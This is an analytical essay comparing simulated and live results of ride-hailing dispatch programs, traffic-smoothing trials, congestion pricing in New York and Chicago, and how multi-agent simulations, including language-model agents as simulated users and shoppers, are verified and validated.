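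Two later DiDi papers each give simulated and live figures for the same program in the same city. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) tests a program that learns during the day, as Lyft's does. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate steps of predicting, scoring and matching with one neural network that builds the whole set of matches. Both studies used cities outside China.

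| Trial | Measure | Simulated gain | Live gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues, first city | Driver income | 4.28% | 1.98% |
| | Requests completed | 3.57% | 0.26% |
| | Requests a driver accepted | 7.08% | 0.09% |
| Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues, second city | Driver income | 1.36% | 1.26% |
| | Requests completed | 1.64% | 0.68% |
| | Requests a driver accepted | 3.46% | 0.53% |
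| Liu and colleagues, one city | Total value of rides | 0.55% | 4.89% |
| | Requests completed | 1.17% | 5.37% |
| | Requests a driver accepted | 0.83% | 3.18% |

In the 2022 trial, the income gain was half the simulated gain in one city and almost as large as simulated in the other. The gains for riders shrank much more. In the first city, the simulator predicted that drivers would accept 7% more requests, but the live change was close to zero. Completed requests there rose by about a quarter of a percent, which riders trying to get a car would hardly have noticed. Income rose by nearly 2%, so most of the extra money probably came from more expensive rides.

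Some of this shrinkage arose because DiDi's live version differed from the simulated one. It left out the part that discards matches likely to end in a cancellation, and it kept business rules that DiDi had tuned for the old program. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues conclude that the simulation is "fairly realistic" because the simulated and live gains point the same way in the two cities where they did both tests. They also ran live tests in three more cities, and in the two smallest the results were mostly negative, with income down 0.7% in one and completed requests down 1.1% in the other. Their published simulations include no small city. They suggest that sending the nearest car is already quite efficient where drivers and requests are sparse.

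The paper reports a larger gain of about 5.3% after DiDi adopted the program in a whole city in late December 2021, and argues that switchback tests tend to understate long-term effects. My carryover example would produce that kind of understatement, but the 5.3% is weak evidence that it occurred. The figure comes from comparing one city with 36 others over a short period that began in the holidays, using a blend of measures that DiDi did not disclose.

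In the 2026 trial, however, a two-week test that switched programs every hour, live gains were four to nine times the simulated ones. One plausible reason is that people responded to better matches in ways that replaying past requests does not reproduce. Across the three cities, drivers were 14% more likely to accept a request, and cancellations after acceptance fell by 7% to 8%.

The other possible reason is carryover that favors the new program. If it completes more rides in its hour, more drivers are still busy when the old program takes over, and the old program's results suffer. One-hour slices are short enough for this to happen, given that Lyft's market took two to three hours to settle. Liu and colleagues treat the matching direction of the two sets of results as proof that simulated improvements also occur in live traffic. Direction may be enough for choosing between two programs,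 but a simulator that is several times too high in one trial and several times too low in another is of little use for predicting the size of a benefit.

Gains also depend on what a program replaces. In the 2026 simulations, the 2022 program produced a slightly lower total value of rides than DiDi's current production system in all three cities.

### Lyft, Uber and DoorDash

Lyft turned its new program on and off for a month across all its markets. With the program on, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver was 13% lower, rider cancellations were 3% lower, and five-star ratings were 1% higher. Azagirre and colleagues estimate that the program brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue.

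The 13% is a cut in the share of requests that found no driver, which makes it look much larger than DiDi's figures. If 5% of requests had found no driver before, a 13% cut would lower that to 4.35%, changing the outcome for about one request in 150. Lyft says that the program added millions of rides a year to a service that already provided hundreds of millions, which suggests a gain of about 1%.

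Lyft used simulators, but Azagirre and colleagues call them imperfect and do not report the gain the simulators predicted. An early version of the program did not account for some complications of the real market and recommended poor matches in a significant number of cases. The real service has cancellations, drivers whom Lyft swaps from one rider to another, and drivers who receive their next match before finishing the current ride.

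Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance*, a company blog post from July 2025, reports a 0.52% increase in driver earnings and a 2.2% reduction in rider cancellations from switchback tests around the world. Uber now uses the method in over 400 cities. The post says simulations were successful but does not give their results. It calls simulation "a tough challenge" because of network effects and changing behavior. Uber also uses the learned values to match and reposition robotaxis on its platform, but the post gives no figures for empty miles.

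DoorDash, a food-delivery company, mostly avoided simulation. Its dispatcher trades off speed against batching, which means giving one courier several orders, much as pooled passengers share a car. Wu, Hou and Xie (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation*, added a small program for each store that adjusts the weight on speed by up to 20% either way. They trained it by picking 0.5% of regions every two hours and trying random adjustments on real orders there. The existing dispatcher still made every assignment, so a bad adjustment could do only limited harm.

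A two-week switchback test at DoorDash covered about 4,000 regions. The share of orders delivered in batches rose by 0.5 percentage points from 47.5%. Couriers spent 1.3 fewer seconds on each delivery, out of more than 19 minutes. Delivery times rose by about one second, which could easily be chance. DoorDash had already tuned its system heavily, so small gains were likely, and only a test of this size could detect them. The level of batching is more striking than the gain, at about twice the share of rides that Uber and Lyft managed to pool in New York, where passengers had to be willing to share a car with strangers.

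None of these trials tests the large savings in the taxi simulations, which came from sharing rides or from dispatching drivers who had previously found their own fares. The companies compared one central dispatcher with a slightly better one, mostly for unshared rides. DiDi had earlier replaced a system that offered each request to all nearby drivers and gave it to whoever answered first. That change was closer to what the simulations describe, but Qin and colleagues do not say how large the gain was.

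### Whether the city gains too

Azagirre and colleagues write that Lyft's change benefited all stakeholders, but they list only drivers, riders and the platform, leaving out everyone else on the road. Sébastien Martin, a co-author, told Kellogg Insight (2023), "There weren't more people using Lyft." The gain came from keeping the same drivers busier. This is more efficient and probably means less empty driving per ride, but the published results from DiDi, Lyft, Uber and DoorDash do not include total vehicle miles or the speed of other traffic.

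The 2026 DiDi trial comes closest, because it measured how long drivers took to reach their passengers. Average pickup time fell by 1.84% while completed rides rose by 3.84%. Waymo's fleet drives roughly 15% of its miles on the way to pickups, 55% with passengers and 30% while waiting. If a fleet with that split saw the same changes, miles followed the same pattern as time, and rides stayed the same length, total miles to pickups would rise by 1.9% because there would be more pickups, and miles with passengers would rise by 3.84%. Together these increases would add about 2.4% to the fleet's mileage, and miles driven while waiting would have to fall by about 8% to cancel that.

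They might fall that much, since busier drivers wait less. Even then, the city benefits only if the extra rides do not replace too many bus trips and walks. A company can therefore run a sound test and find a true gain for its riders and drivers without knowing whether it has made traffic better or worse.

### One controlled car among many

Traffic smoothing is a different kind of coordination that mostly helps other drivers. In dense traffic, one driver brakes a little, the next brakes harder, and a stop-and-go wave travels backward along the road, even without an accident or bottleneck. Researchers had proposed, based on simulations, that a few self-driving cars could absorb these waves.

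Suppose the car ahead alternates between 20 seconds at 10 meters per second and 20 seconds at 2. A human driver copies this pattern, but a controlled car can hold the average speed of 6 meters per second. The gap in front of it grows by 80 meters while the car ahead is fast and shrinks by 80 meters while it is slow. The cars behind can then follow at a steady speed instead of repeatedly braking and accelerating. This saves fuel, reduces wear and improves safety, but nobody in this example arrives sooner, because the average speed is the same.

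*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial with real cars in Arizona. The trial used 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane ring 260 meters around, which gave each car about 12 meters of road. One was the controlled car, and University of Arizona employees drove the rest. In one run, a stop-and-go wave had formed after 93 seconds, and after 327 seconds the controlled car was damping it. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), an overview of the field, the wave came back when a human took over the controlled car again. Turning the control on and then off among the same drivers is similar to a small switchback test, and it gives strong evidence that the controlled car caused the damping.

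The ring is also an unusually favorable place to smooth traffic. Its cars form a closed loop, so a wave that passes the controlled car returns to it, and the car can act on the same wave repeatedly. *Energy and Flow Effects of Optimal Automated Driving in Mixed Traffic* (2020) warns that tight strings of cars on ring tracks can spread or damp disturbances in unrealistic ways. A single-lane ring also prevents lane changes, whereas drivers on a highway are likely to move into an 80-meter gap from the next lane.

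In 2022 a research consortium called CIRCLES tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, with 100 vehicles in ordinary traffic. The 2023 overview calls it the largest experiment with automated vehicles on an open highway up to then. Cameras on roadside poles tracked every vehicle, so the researchers had data on the surrounding drivers as well as the controlled cars.

Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, found that a single controlled vehicle in one of the road's four lanes reduced both the variation in speed over time and the differences in speed between vehicles. The effect seen on the ring therefore also appeared on a real highway, where the other drivers had not signed up for an experiment and could change lanes.

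The size of the public benefit is harder to judge. A test of one vehicle in one lane cannot establish the combined effect of 100, and steadier speeds are not a measure of fuel or time saved. The comparison is also weaker than on the ring, because the drivers on an open road change between runs. Much of any saving goes to the people behind the controlled car. A ride-hailing company keeps some of the gain from a better dispatcher, but a company that smoothed traffic for a whole highway would have little to charge for.

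*A Fleet of Miniature Cars for Experiments in Cooperative Driving* (Hyldmar, He and Prorok, 2019) reports a much larger figure from 16 robotic cars at 1:24 scale on a two-lane miniature freeway. Cooperation improved traffic flow by about 35% compared with the same cars driving without it. The steering and the wireless links were real, so the test could expose faults that a pure simulation would hide. But the drivers were programs that the researchers had chosen, and every car could cooperate, whereas on the ring about one car in 21 was under control and people drove the rest. The 35% is therefore closer to a simulation result than to a field result.

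## Which assumptions failed, and how much each one matters

DiDi, Lyft and Uber improved their dispatch programs by a percent or two, which is far less than the gap between the taxi simulations and real streets. Several assumptions failed at once, and a short calculation shows how their effects combine.

### A formula for net driving

Let D be the direct miles, the distance passengers would cover if each party rode alone from start to destination. A fleet drives fewer miles when passengers share and more when its cars run empty:

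fleet miles = D × (1 − p) / u

Here p is the share of direct miles that pooling saves, and u is the share of the fleet's miles with a rider aboard. The service also takes some other cars off the road:

displaced miles = D × s × k

Here s is the share of the direct distance that riders would otherwise have covered by car, and k is the number of miles such a car drives per direct mile. For people who drive themselves, k is about 1. It is higher for taxis and lifts from friends, because those cars also travel without the passenger. Total driving falls only if

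(1 − p) / u < s × k

The example assumes 100 trips of four miles each, or 400 direct miles, with k set to 1. The inputs below are illustrative. The first row combines favorable assumptions from different simulations, and each later row changes one of them to a value closer to what researchers have measured.

| Conditions | p | u | s | Fleet miles | Displaced miles | Net miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
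| Favorable assumptions | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1 | 311 | 400 | −89 |
| More empty driving | 0.30 | 0.54 | 1 | 519 | 400 | +119 |
| Little pooling as well | 0.05 | 0.54 | 1 | 704 | 400 | +304 |
| Half the distance not from cars | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 704 | 200 | +504 |

The pooling saving of 0.30 is close to the 32% that Santi and colleagues calculated for real-time pairing. The occupied share of 0.90 matches Fagnant and Kockelman's fleet, which drove about a tenth of its miles empty. Waymo's cars had a rider for 54% of their miles through 2025, compared with 54% to 62% for Uber and Lyft. The lower pooling saving of 0.05 comes from Schaller's assumptions, under which pooling saves about 5% of direct miles. In the surveys he collected, 39% to 52% of riders would otherwise have gone by car, so 0.5 is toward the generous end, although the surveys count trips, not miles.

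In the last row, each mile the fleet drives displaces 0.28 miles of other driving. Erhardt and colleagues estimated 0.31 from road speeds in San Francisco. The match is partly luck, since the inputs come from several cities, but it suggests that the example's estimate is about the right size.

The number of miles each change adds depends on the order in which the changes are applied. In the table's order, the three changes add 207, 185 and 200 miles, so they look about equally important. If pooling falls before empty driving rises, the drop in pooling adds only 111 miles and the empty driving adds 281. A drop in pooling adds more miles when the cars are also running empty between rides.

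Using a ratio avoids the problem, because each change contributes the same factor whatever the order. Fleet miles per displaced mile rise from 0.78 in the first row to 3.52 in the last, a factor of 4.5. On these inputs, what riders would otherwise have done (s) matters most, accounting for a factor of 2, followed by empty driving (u) at 1.67 and pooling (p) at 1.36.

Driving falls, however, only when all three inputs return to their favorable values. If we start from the last row and restore only s to 1, driving is still up by 304 miles. Restoring only u leaves it up by 222 miles, and restoring only p leaves it up by 319. Restoring s and u, the best pair, still leaves it up by 22 miles.

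The next table gives the share of direct miles that pooling has to save before total driving starts to fall.

| Share of fleet miles with a rider (u) | s × k = 1 | s × k = 0.8 | s × k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 46% | 57% | 73% |
| 0.70 | 30% | 44% | 65% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 28% | 55% |

At Waymo's level of empty driving, pooling would have to cut the miles driven with passengers by more than 46% to reduce total driving, even if every rider had left a private car at home. Santi and colleagues got a 40% saving by pairing passengers, and they assumed perfect knowledge of the day's trips.

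The condition was much easier to meet in the taxi simulations. Everyone in the records had taken a taxi, so s was 1, and the displaced taxis also ran empty between fares, so k was 1/u. If the new fleet runs empty as often as the old one did, u cancels and the condition becomes 1 − p < 1, so any pooling reduces driving.

### Fixed demand

This assumption failed most clearly and has the largest effect in the example. Besides the rider surveys, Diao and colleagues found that transit ridership fell by 8.9% after ride-hailing arrived. A fixed list of trips also cannot account for how riders respond to prices. Leccese (2025) studied a Chicago tax of up to $3 on solo ride-hailing trips that start or end downtown, with smaller charges on other rides. Fares rose by more than the tax, and people took fewer rides outside downtown.

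The size of the error varies by city. In Austin, about four in ten former Uber and Lyft customers switched to a private car when the companies left, and only 3% switched to transit. With s at 0.9, the last row of the example would show an increase of 344 miles instead of 504. Assuming fixed demand therefore understates the harm most in cities with good transit. Elsewhere the error is smaller, but empty driving and the lack of pooling still increase total miles.

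### Willingness to share

The simulated passengers accepted any match within the delay limit, but in New York the share of Uber and Lyft trips that were matched peaked at under a quarter.

Much of the benefit disappears when simulated travelers can refuse to share a ride. *Spatiotemporal variability of ride-pooling potential* (2023) simulates half a year of New York trips in which travelers pool only if the discount makes the shared ride worth it to them. A 32% discount cuts vehicle hours by only 13.7%. With a 20% discount, average occupancy falls from 1.35 to 1.1. If vehicle miles fell by the same 13.7%, the last row of the example would show an increase of 439 miles. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the simulation keeps the number of travelers fixed, and a real 32% discount would draw some people off the bus.

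Low use may be part of the reason few riders are willing to share. *Scale Effects in Ridesplitting* (Liu, Devunuri and colleagues, 2023) examined the trips that ride-hailing companies reported to Chicago from January to September 2019. When more riders asked to share, the companies matched more of them, detours were shorter, shared fares were lower relative to solo fares, and a larger proportion of riders were willing to share. This is only an association, and busy periods differ from quiet ones in other ways. But it fits the way matching works, and it suggests that a service with few sharers could be stuck with long detours and small discounts that more sharers would improve. The simulations started with everyone already taking part, so they left out the hardest stage, which is attracting enough riders for sharing to work well.

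### One operator and obedient vehicles

Splitting the market between companies seems to matter less. Vazifeh and colleagues found that two companies sharing the trips evenly would need only 4% to 6% more vehicles in total than a single company. Splitting the market could harm pooling more, because each company would have fewer requests to match, and the Chicago data suggest that matches are worse when demand is thin.

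Using cars that always follow central instructions has made little difference to average mileage either, since Waymo's cars run empty about as much as those of Uber and Lyft. Relying on central instructions may even be a liability in an emergency, as in the San Francisco blackout.

A less visible assumption did more harm. Researchers chose the fleet size and where idle cars waited to suit the experiment, but a company makes those choices in its own interest. In Beojone and Geroliminis's simulation of Shenzhen, revenue was highest with 5,500 cars, but journeys were shortest with 2,500.

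According to the Metropolitan Transportation Authority's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026), yellow taxis and the cars of large ride-hailing companies drove 62% of their miles in Manhattan below 60th Street with a paying passenger in the first eight months of 2025, 34% while cruising, and 4% on the way to a booked pickup. A better matching program mainly reduces the miles driven to pickups. The cruising miles depend on how many cars are out, how many people want rides, and whether a waiting car can park.

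### Road speeds and curb stops

The formula measures miles driven rather than the delay that residents notice. Every simulation that kept road speeds fixed got delay wrong, leaving out the extra delay if the fleet adds traffic and the time saved if it removes traffic. The error was large in San Francisco, where 5% more driving came with 33% more delay.

Leaving out curb stops, by contrast, always makes the fleet look better than it is. Pooling cannot reduce these stops much, because two parties who share a car usually still need two pickups and two drop-offs. A driver who uses a garage makes no stop in a traffic lane. A pooled fleet could therefore pass the test in the formula and still slow a busy avenue.

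### Lower car ownership

Forecasts that one shared car would replace about ten private ones assumed that people would give up their cars, but they mostly did not. Diao and colleagues found no significant change in car ownership overall, and in San Francisco Erhardt and colleagues report an average of 1.08 cars per household in 2010 and 1.10 in 2016.

However, the citywide average of cars per household is too coarse to settle the question. Ride-hailing added about 279,000 vehicle miles a day to the roads studied. If each car given up would otherwise have been driven 25 miles a day, about 11,000 residents giving up a car would have offset that. In a city of some 360,000 households, that is 0.03 cars per household, so ownership could have reached 1.13 without ride-hailing, and we could not tell from the average.

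The road speeds are better evidence. If drivers had given up their cars, traffic would have been lighter than the travel model predicted, but it was heavier, especially where and when ride-hailing cars were busiest. There could still be a small long-run saving in quieter neighborhoods. Erhardt and colleagues point out another weakness in the surveys that link ride-hailing to fewer cars. The surveys count the private driving that users give up but not the driving done by the cars that pick them up.

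### Whether "could" is a defense

Defenders can argue that the simulations described what a well-managed system could do, and that nobody has built one. Erhardt and colleagues accept a version of this argument for the Lisbon study, but they do not accept the study as a forecast of what ride-hailing companies would do. The International Transport Forum's *Transition to Shared Mobility* acknowledges that the Forum's two earlier Lisbon studies did not address implementation.

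The reply is fair as far as the arithmetic goes. Engineers often ask whether something is possible before asking how to achieve it, and a city that wanted a pooled fleet would need to know how many vehicles to buy.

The simulations are a weaker guide to policy because their conditions are hard to meet. A city can license a single operator and limit empty driving by contract, but requiring people to ride with strangers or give up their cars would be harder. The transition also looks worse than full adoption. In the Forum's Lisbon simulation, the pooled fleet added 30% to weekday driving at the halfway stage, compared with 6% at full adoption. A government would have to defend the project for years while traffic got worse, although keeping the buses running would lessen the problem.

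People also tend to leave out the conditions when they repeat claims about what shared fleets could achieve. In March 2018 the Forum's website listed an article by EURACTIV (2018) with a summary saying that ride sharing could cut Lisbon's congestion by 95% and its traffic emissions by 33%, but the summary did not say what those cuts would require.

Such a claim would be much more useful if it included the threshold. For example, if half the riders' distance comes from cars and u is 0.54, pooling has to save 73% of direct miles. Each mile driven with passengers would then have to cover 3.7 miles of solo trips, which requires something closer to a minibus than a shared taxi. That is consistent with the Forum's later Lisbon result, in which driving fell once on-demand buses were added to the shared taxis.

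### What road pricing can supply

If creating the missing conditions takes a manager, the best-tested tool is a charge for using the road. Since January 5, 2025, drivers of most cars entering Manhattan below 60th Street have paid $9 at peak hours. Taxi passengers instead pay $0.75 per trip, and Uber and Lyft passengers pay $1.50.

The toll reduced driving. The MTA reports that 11% fewer vehicles entered the zone from January to October 2025 than it would have expected without the toll. It also estimates that miles driven inside the zone fell by 7.1% from January to September, compared with a year earlier. That estimate is imprecise because it averages the results of two models from a traffic data company, which were falls of about 4% and 10%.

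Measures of speed disagree more:

- From vehicle GPS data, the MTA found that average speeds in peak toll hours rose by 4.6%, counting the two highways along Manhattan's edges.
- From taxi and ride-hailing records, Adam Schmidt of the Citizens Budget Commission found that trips entirely inside the zone went from 8.45 to 8.50 miles per hour, a gain of under 1%. He presented this at a webinar, the Transportation Research Board's *New York City Congestion Pricing* (2026).
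- SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reports that the city's own yellow-taxi indicator fell to 6.5 miles per hour, the lowest in its open records.
- Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, used Google Maps data and estimated that the toll raised speeds on the zone's roads by 11%.

Only the last figure is an estimate of the toll's own effect. Cook and colleagues combined traffic data from other large American cities into a stand-in for New York without a toll. The other figures compare New York with its own past. Charles Komanoff, a policy analyst whose traffic model helped the state design the toll, calculated from some 200 million trip records that speeds in the zone fell by about 5% a year from 2022 to 2024. In *Congestion Pricing, One Year In* (2026), he concluded that speeds barely above the previous year's were a real gain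 against that trend. The 11% also applies to stretches of road, and for whole trips within the zone Cook and colleagues found a gain of 4%.

Their estimate fell from 15% in the first four months to 10% afterward, which they attribute to drivers returning after learning that the streets were faster. They argue that the toll preserves some of the gain because returning drivers still have to pay it, whereas extra traffic on a new road can use up the whole gain. By the same reasoning, if a pooled fleet cleared cars from the streets of a city without a toll, other drivers would probably fill much of the space. The simulations left out this response, which a toll would limit.

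The toll had much less effect on taxis and ride-hailing cars. Their combined mileage in the area fell by 0.7% in the first eight months of 2025, and the share driven with a passenger rose from 61.8% to 61.9%. Yellow taxi mileage rose by 9.7% while ride-hailing mileage fell by 4.5%, which the MTA attributes to trends that began before the toll. By 2026 the gap between private and hired cars was growing. From March to mid-September, SparkyData found that weekday entries by cars, pickups and vans were down 7% from a year earlier, while entries by taxis and ride-hailing cars were up 2%. Given each group's share of traffic, that is roughly one more hired-car entry for every five or six fewer private ones. Some former drivers may have switched to hired cars, but the toll cameras cannot show who is inside.

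Empty driving did not change because passengers pay the charge per trip, so no charge applies while a car circles empty. The MTA says the per-trip plan was meant to address concerns about drivers' jobs. According to *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), an earlier version of Cook and colleagues' paper, the economists Ostrovsky and Yang argue that the charge is too low because a taxi trip probably causes as much congestion as a private one. With earlier surcharges, the total is $3.25 for a taxi and $4.25 for an Uber or Lyft, still less than half the toll on a private car.

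How much traffic escapes the full toll is uncertain. Komanoff told the webinar that taxis and ride-hailing cars account for nearly half of the miles driven in the zone. By the MTA's figures, their share is much lower, about 19% to 24% for the zone and its bordering highways together. Even if taxis and ride-hailing cars drove all their miles inside the zone, their share there would be no more than 36%.

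Komanoff proposes replacing the per-trip charge with one of 5 cents a minute for taxis and 10 cents for Uber and Lyft. The charge would stay at $1.50 on a 15-minute Uber ride and rise to $3 on a slow 30-minute ride across Midtown. That would discourage long trips at slow hours but leave empty cars uncharged. A separate proposal would charge Ubers an extra 5 cents for each minute they wait in the zone without a fare, or $1 for 20 minutes. He estimates that each change would raise speeds by about one percentage point. Those estimates come from his own spreadsheet model, which also hasn't been tested against how drivers and companies respond on the street.

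In January 2020, Chicago introduced a tax that charged more for solo rides. According to Leccese, it led downtown riders to replace solo trips with shared ones. *The Short-term Impact of Congestion Taxes on Ridesourcing Demand and Traffic Congestion* (2022) also found fewer solo trips and more shared ones, with a smaller drop in solo trips in the morning and evening. So price can increase pooling, at least for a while, but there are only about ten weeks of evidence because the companies suspended pooled rides that March.

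Downtown traffic did not improve significantly. According to the same study, this was likely because ride-hailing carried only 2.76% of trips to, from or within downtown at weekday peak hours, while private cars carried 31.79%. A tax on ride-hailing alone did not apply to most of the cars on the road.

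## Testing multi-agent AI systems in simulation before deployment

The arithmetic in the taxi simulations was sound, and the researchers disclosed most of the assumptions that later failed on real streets. Checking their code more carefully would not have found the problem. Simulation specialists therefore distinguish verification, which checks that a program does what its programmers intended, from validation, which checks that it predicts the real system well enough for the decision it will inform.

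A fleet simulator that treats speeds in kilometers per hour as miles per hour fails verification, because its cars drive 61% faster than the modeler intended. A simulator that keeps every car at the taxi speeds of 2011, as the modeler intended, passes verification but can still fail validation, because a large enough fleet would change those speeds.

### What each check can find

Verification and validation are common terms in agent-based modeling, in which a program simulates many separate decision-makers and the modeler studies the combined result. Besides verification, *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) covers whether the data and assumptions are valid and whether the model has operational validity, meaning its output is accurate enough for the model's purpose in the conditions where people will use it. By these standards, the 2014 taxi study had excellent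 data but relied on the weak assumption that every passenger would agree to share. Nobody could test its operational validity because no city had a pooled taxi fleet to compare with the output.

Calling a simulator validated means little unless the company also names the decision it is supposed to support. *Empirical Validation and Verification*, a guide for agent-based modelers from Iowa State University, cites the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful, and asks what they are useful for. Santi and colleagues' model was useful for showing that a computer could pair trips quickly enough to run a service, but not for forecasting congestion.

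Some mistakes fall between verification and validation. Galán (2009), in *Errors and artefacts in agent based modelling*, distinguishes errors from artefacts, which arise when the program runs as intended but the modeler credits a result to the wrong assumption. Levin and colleagues avoided an artefact in their Austin simulation by also running private cars through the fleet's signal-free intersections. Without that comparison, they might have credited pooling with a gain that came from the intersections.

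### Why a good fit to the past can mislead

Modelers often validate a simulation by running it on past conditions and comparing the output with records. A simulation that fails this check is probably wrong, but one that passes may still be useless for forecasting behavior that the new system will change.

Two models can fit the same travel records and still disagree about the effect of a new service. In the logit formula for choosing between a car ride and a bus, the share of travelers who choose each depends on the cost gap between them and on k, which measures how strongly people react to that gap. Suppose 35% of travelers took the car ride last year. One modeler explains this with a gap of $2 and a k of 0.3 per dollar. Another assumes that finding a cab is more trouble and uses a gap of $6 and a k of 0.1. Both models reproduce the 35%. If a new service then cuts the cost of a ride by $4,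 the first model predicts that 65% of travelers will take it, and the second predicts 45%. Nobody can tell from last year's records which model is right, however many trips they contain, because the price never changed.

Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold after the policy changes, a problem economists call the Lucas critique. Replaying recorded trips in a simulation is the extreme case. The simulated demand is copied from past trips, so its perfect match with them is no evidence about next year's demand.

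A better check is whether a model predicts a change that was not in the data used to fit it. Erhardt and colleagues did this with a travel model fitted to 2010, comparing its predicted growth in traffic with the growth observed by 2016 on about 1,450 stretches of road. That success covered only the response to new residents, jobs and streets, so it would not have validated a forecast of how many people would take Uber.

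Modeling individual vehicles realistically doesn't help much if the simulation misjudges how people will respond to the fleet. Suppose a simulator models steering, braking and routes well enough to estimate miles per trip to within 1%. If the company plans for 10,000 trips a day and low fares attract 14,000, the fleet will still drive about 40% more miles than forecast.

Vehicles that work well alone can also fail together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers trained one model to follow the US convention of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and another to follow an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Two untrained copies failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated encounters. The two trained models, each competent by its own country's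 convention, failed in 31 of 40. The encounters took place only in text, with a program describing road scenes and the two models choosing what to do. The models are old now, and the researchers chose conventions that were bound to clash, so the result is weak evidence of how often such clashes would occur in practice.

Hammond and colleagues also measured how small errors add up. They had a language model rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles and asked ten factual questions about each version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The loss was roughly 6% per rewrite, which a tester who checked only one might have accepted.

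### Eight steps drawn from the fleet case

The fleet case suggests a procedure for testing any system in which many decision-makers affect one another. Each step would have caught a particular failure.

1. State the outcome that matters before running anything. The Lisbon simulation was good news for anyone counting cars and bad news for anyone counting miles.

2. Let users and rivals respond. Riders should be able to leave the bus when fares fall, other drivers to return when streets clear, and each company to choose the fleet size that pays best. This would have caught the loss of transit riders, and probably the surplus of cars that New York's agencies found cruising in Manhattan.

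3. Vary participation. A shared ride needs two willing passengers, so if 20% of passengers are willing and they are spread evenly, only 4% of the possible pairs remain. The 2014 study assumed that everyone was willing, so it missed how few rides real services would match.

4. Include several operators that do not coordinate, and make them unequal. An even split cost little in Vazifeh and colleagues' test, but Séjourné and colleagues found far more empty driving when companies were strong in different neighborhoods. A test with an even split misses most of the harm.

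5. Publish the conditions under which the benefit disappears. Readers of the 2014 study could then have compared the number of extra taxi trips that would cancel its saving with the number of people on the subway. The net-driving formula produces thresholds of this kind for any fleet.

6. Record predictions in advance, with a range and a date. Ratti could call his research "technically right" in 2023 partly because nobody had written down what it implied for traffic once people could share rides. Suppose he had predicted in 2014 that taxis and ride-hailing cars would together drive 10% to 25% fewer miles in Manhattan by 2018. The forecast would have been plainly wrong, and everyone would have known sooner.

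7. Compare the predictions with results in a staged release. Whole areas or time slots should switch together, as in switchback tests, because riders compete for the same cars. Each stage also has to be big enough to measure. On a full road with 90 seconds of delay, 1% more cars adds less than four seconds, which would disappear in ordinary daily variation. The stage has to last long enough, too, for people to change how they travel. The tester should write down beforehand what result would stop the expansion.

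8. Secure the data needed to check before granting permission. Researchers in San Francisco had neither the companies' trip records nor, by the time Roy asked, the road speeds for 2012. Someone must therefore save the baseline as well.

These steps would not have produced a precise forecast, because nobody knew in 2014 how many subway riders would switch at a given fare, so any value of k would have been a guess. Running the taxi model over a plausible range of responses would probably have given results from a large cut in driving to a large increase. A range that wide is a good reason to start with one neighborhood, but it makes a poor headline, so researchers and companies have some incentive to leave it out.

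### Language models as simulated users

If a simulation lets users respond, its simulated people must react to prices and waiting times as real people do. Language models seem like an easy way to create them, because a tester can describe a commuter in a paragraph and ask the model whether she would take the robotaxi or the bus.

Simulations built from interacting language-model agents have a weak record so far. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 papers that used such agents to represent human behavior. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective validation, such as asking crowd workers, the researchers or another language model whether the behavior seemed believable. None ran the sensitivity analysis needed to show which inputs drive the results. Most relied on a single run, although a language model can answer the same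 question differently each time.

Even when researchers compared their simulations with real data, they often checked the wrong thing. Researchers who simulate social media usually want to know how a change to the platform would affect what users do, which depends on when and how users react to one another. Larooij and Törnberg found that they tended to check instead whether the simulated posts were written like real ones. One team reproduced the herd effect on Reddit, in which an early like or dislike leads other users to follow, but the effect was stronger among its agents than among people. A transport test with such agents might exaggerate how fast a new service catches on.

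One check is to compare how simulated and real riders respond to Chicago's 2020 ride-hailing tax, but a match could come from memory because the outcome may be in the language model's training data. Larooij and Törnberg warn of this problem for historical events in general. Their literature search ended in March 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Better models write more believable answers, which makes it harder to notice when the simulated riders' choices are wrong.

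### Agents that buy and sell for people

In other simulations the agents stand for themselves, because the product under test is the agent. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which one language-model agent shops for each customer and another answers for each business. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, either restaurants or contractors. Programs generated all the customers, menus and prices. The score for a purchase is

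U = V × F − P

V is what the customer would pay to have the whole request met, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity requested and 0 otherwise, and P is the price. Suppose a customer wants a plate of tacos that costs $10 on average, at a restaurant with live music. Buying it for $9 at a place with music scores 20 − 9 = 11. Buying it for $7 at a place without music scores 0 − 7 = −7, because the purchase doesn't meet the whole request.

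When the search tool gave agents the three best-matching businesses, the best models came close to the highest possible total customer score. When agents had to search for themselves, they did worse, though the leading models still beat a buyer who picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored the amenities. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 cut the total score by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

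The agents also tended to take the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues found that responding first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although in the least biased case GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Businesses in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from better food or lower prices. Ride-hailing companies had a similar reason to put so many cars on Manhattan's streets.

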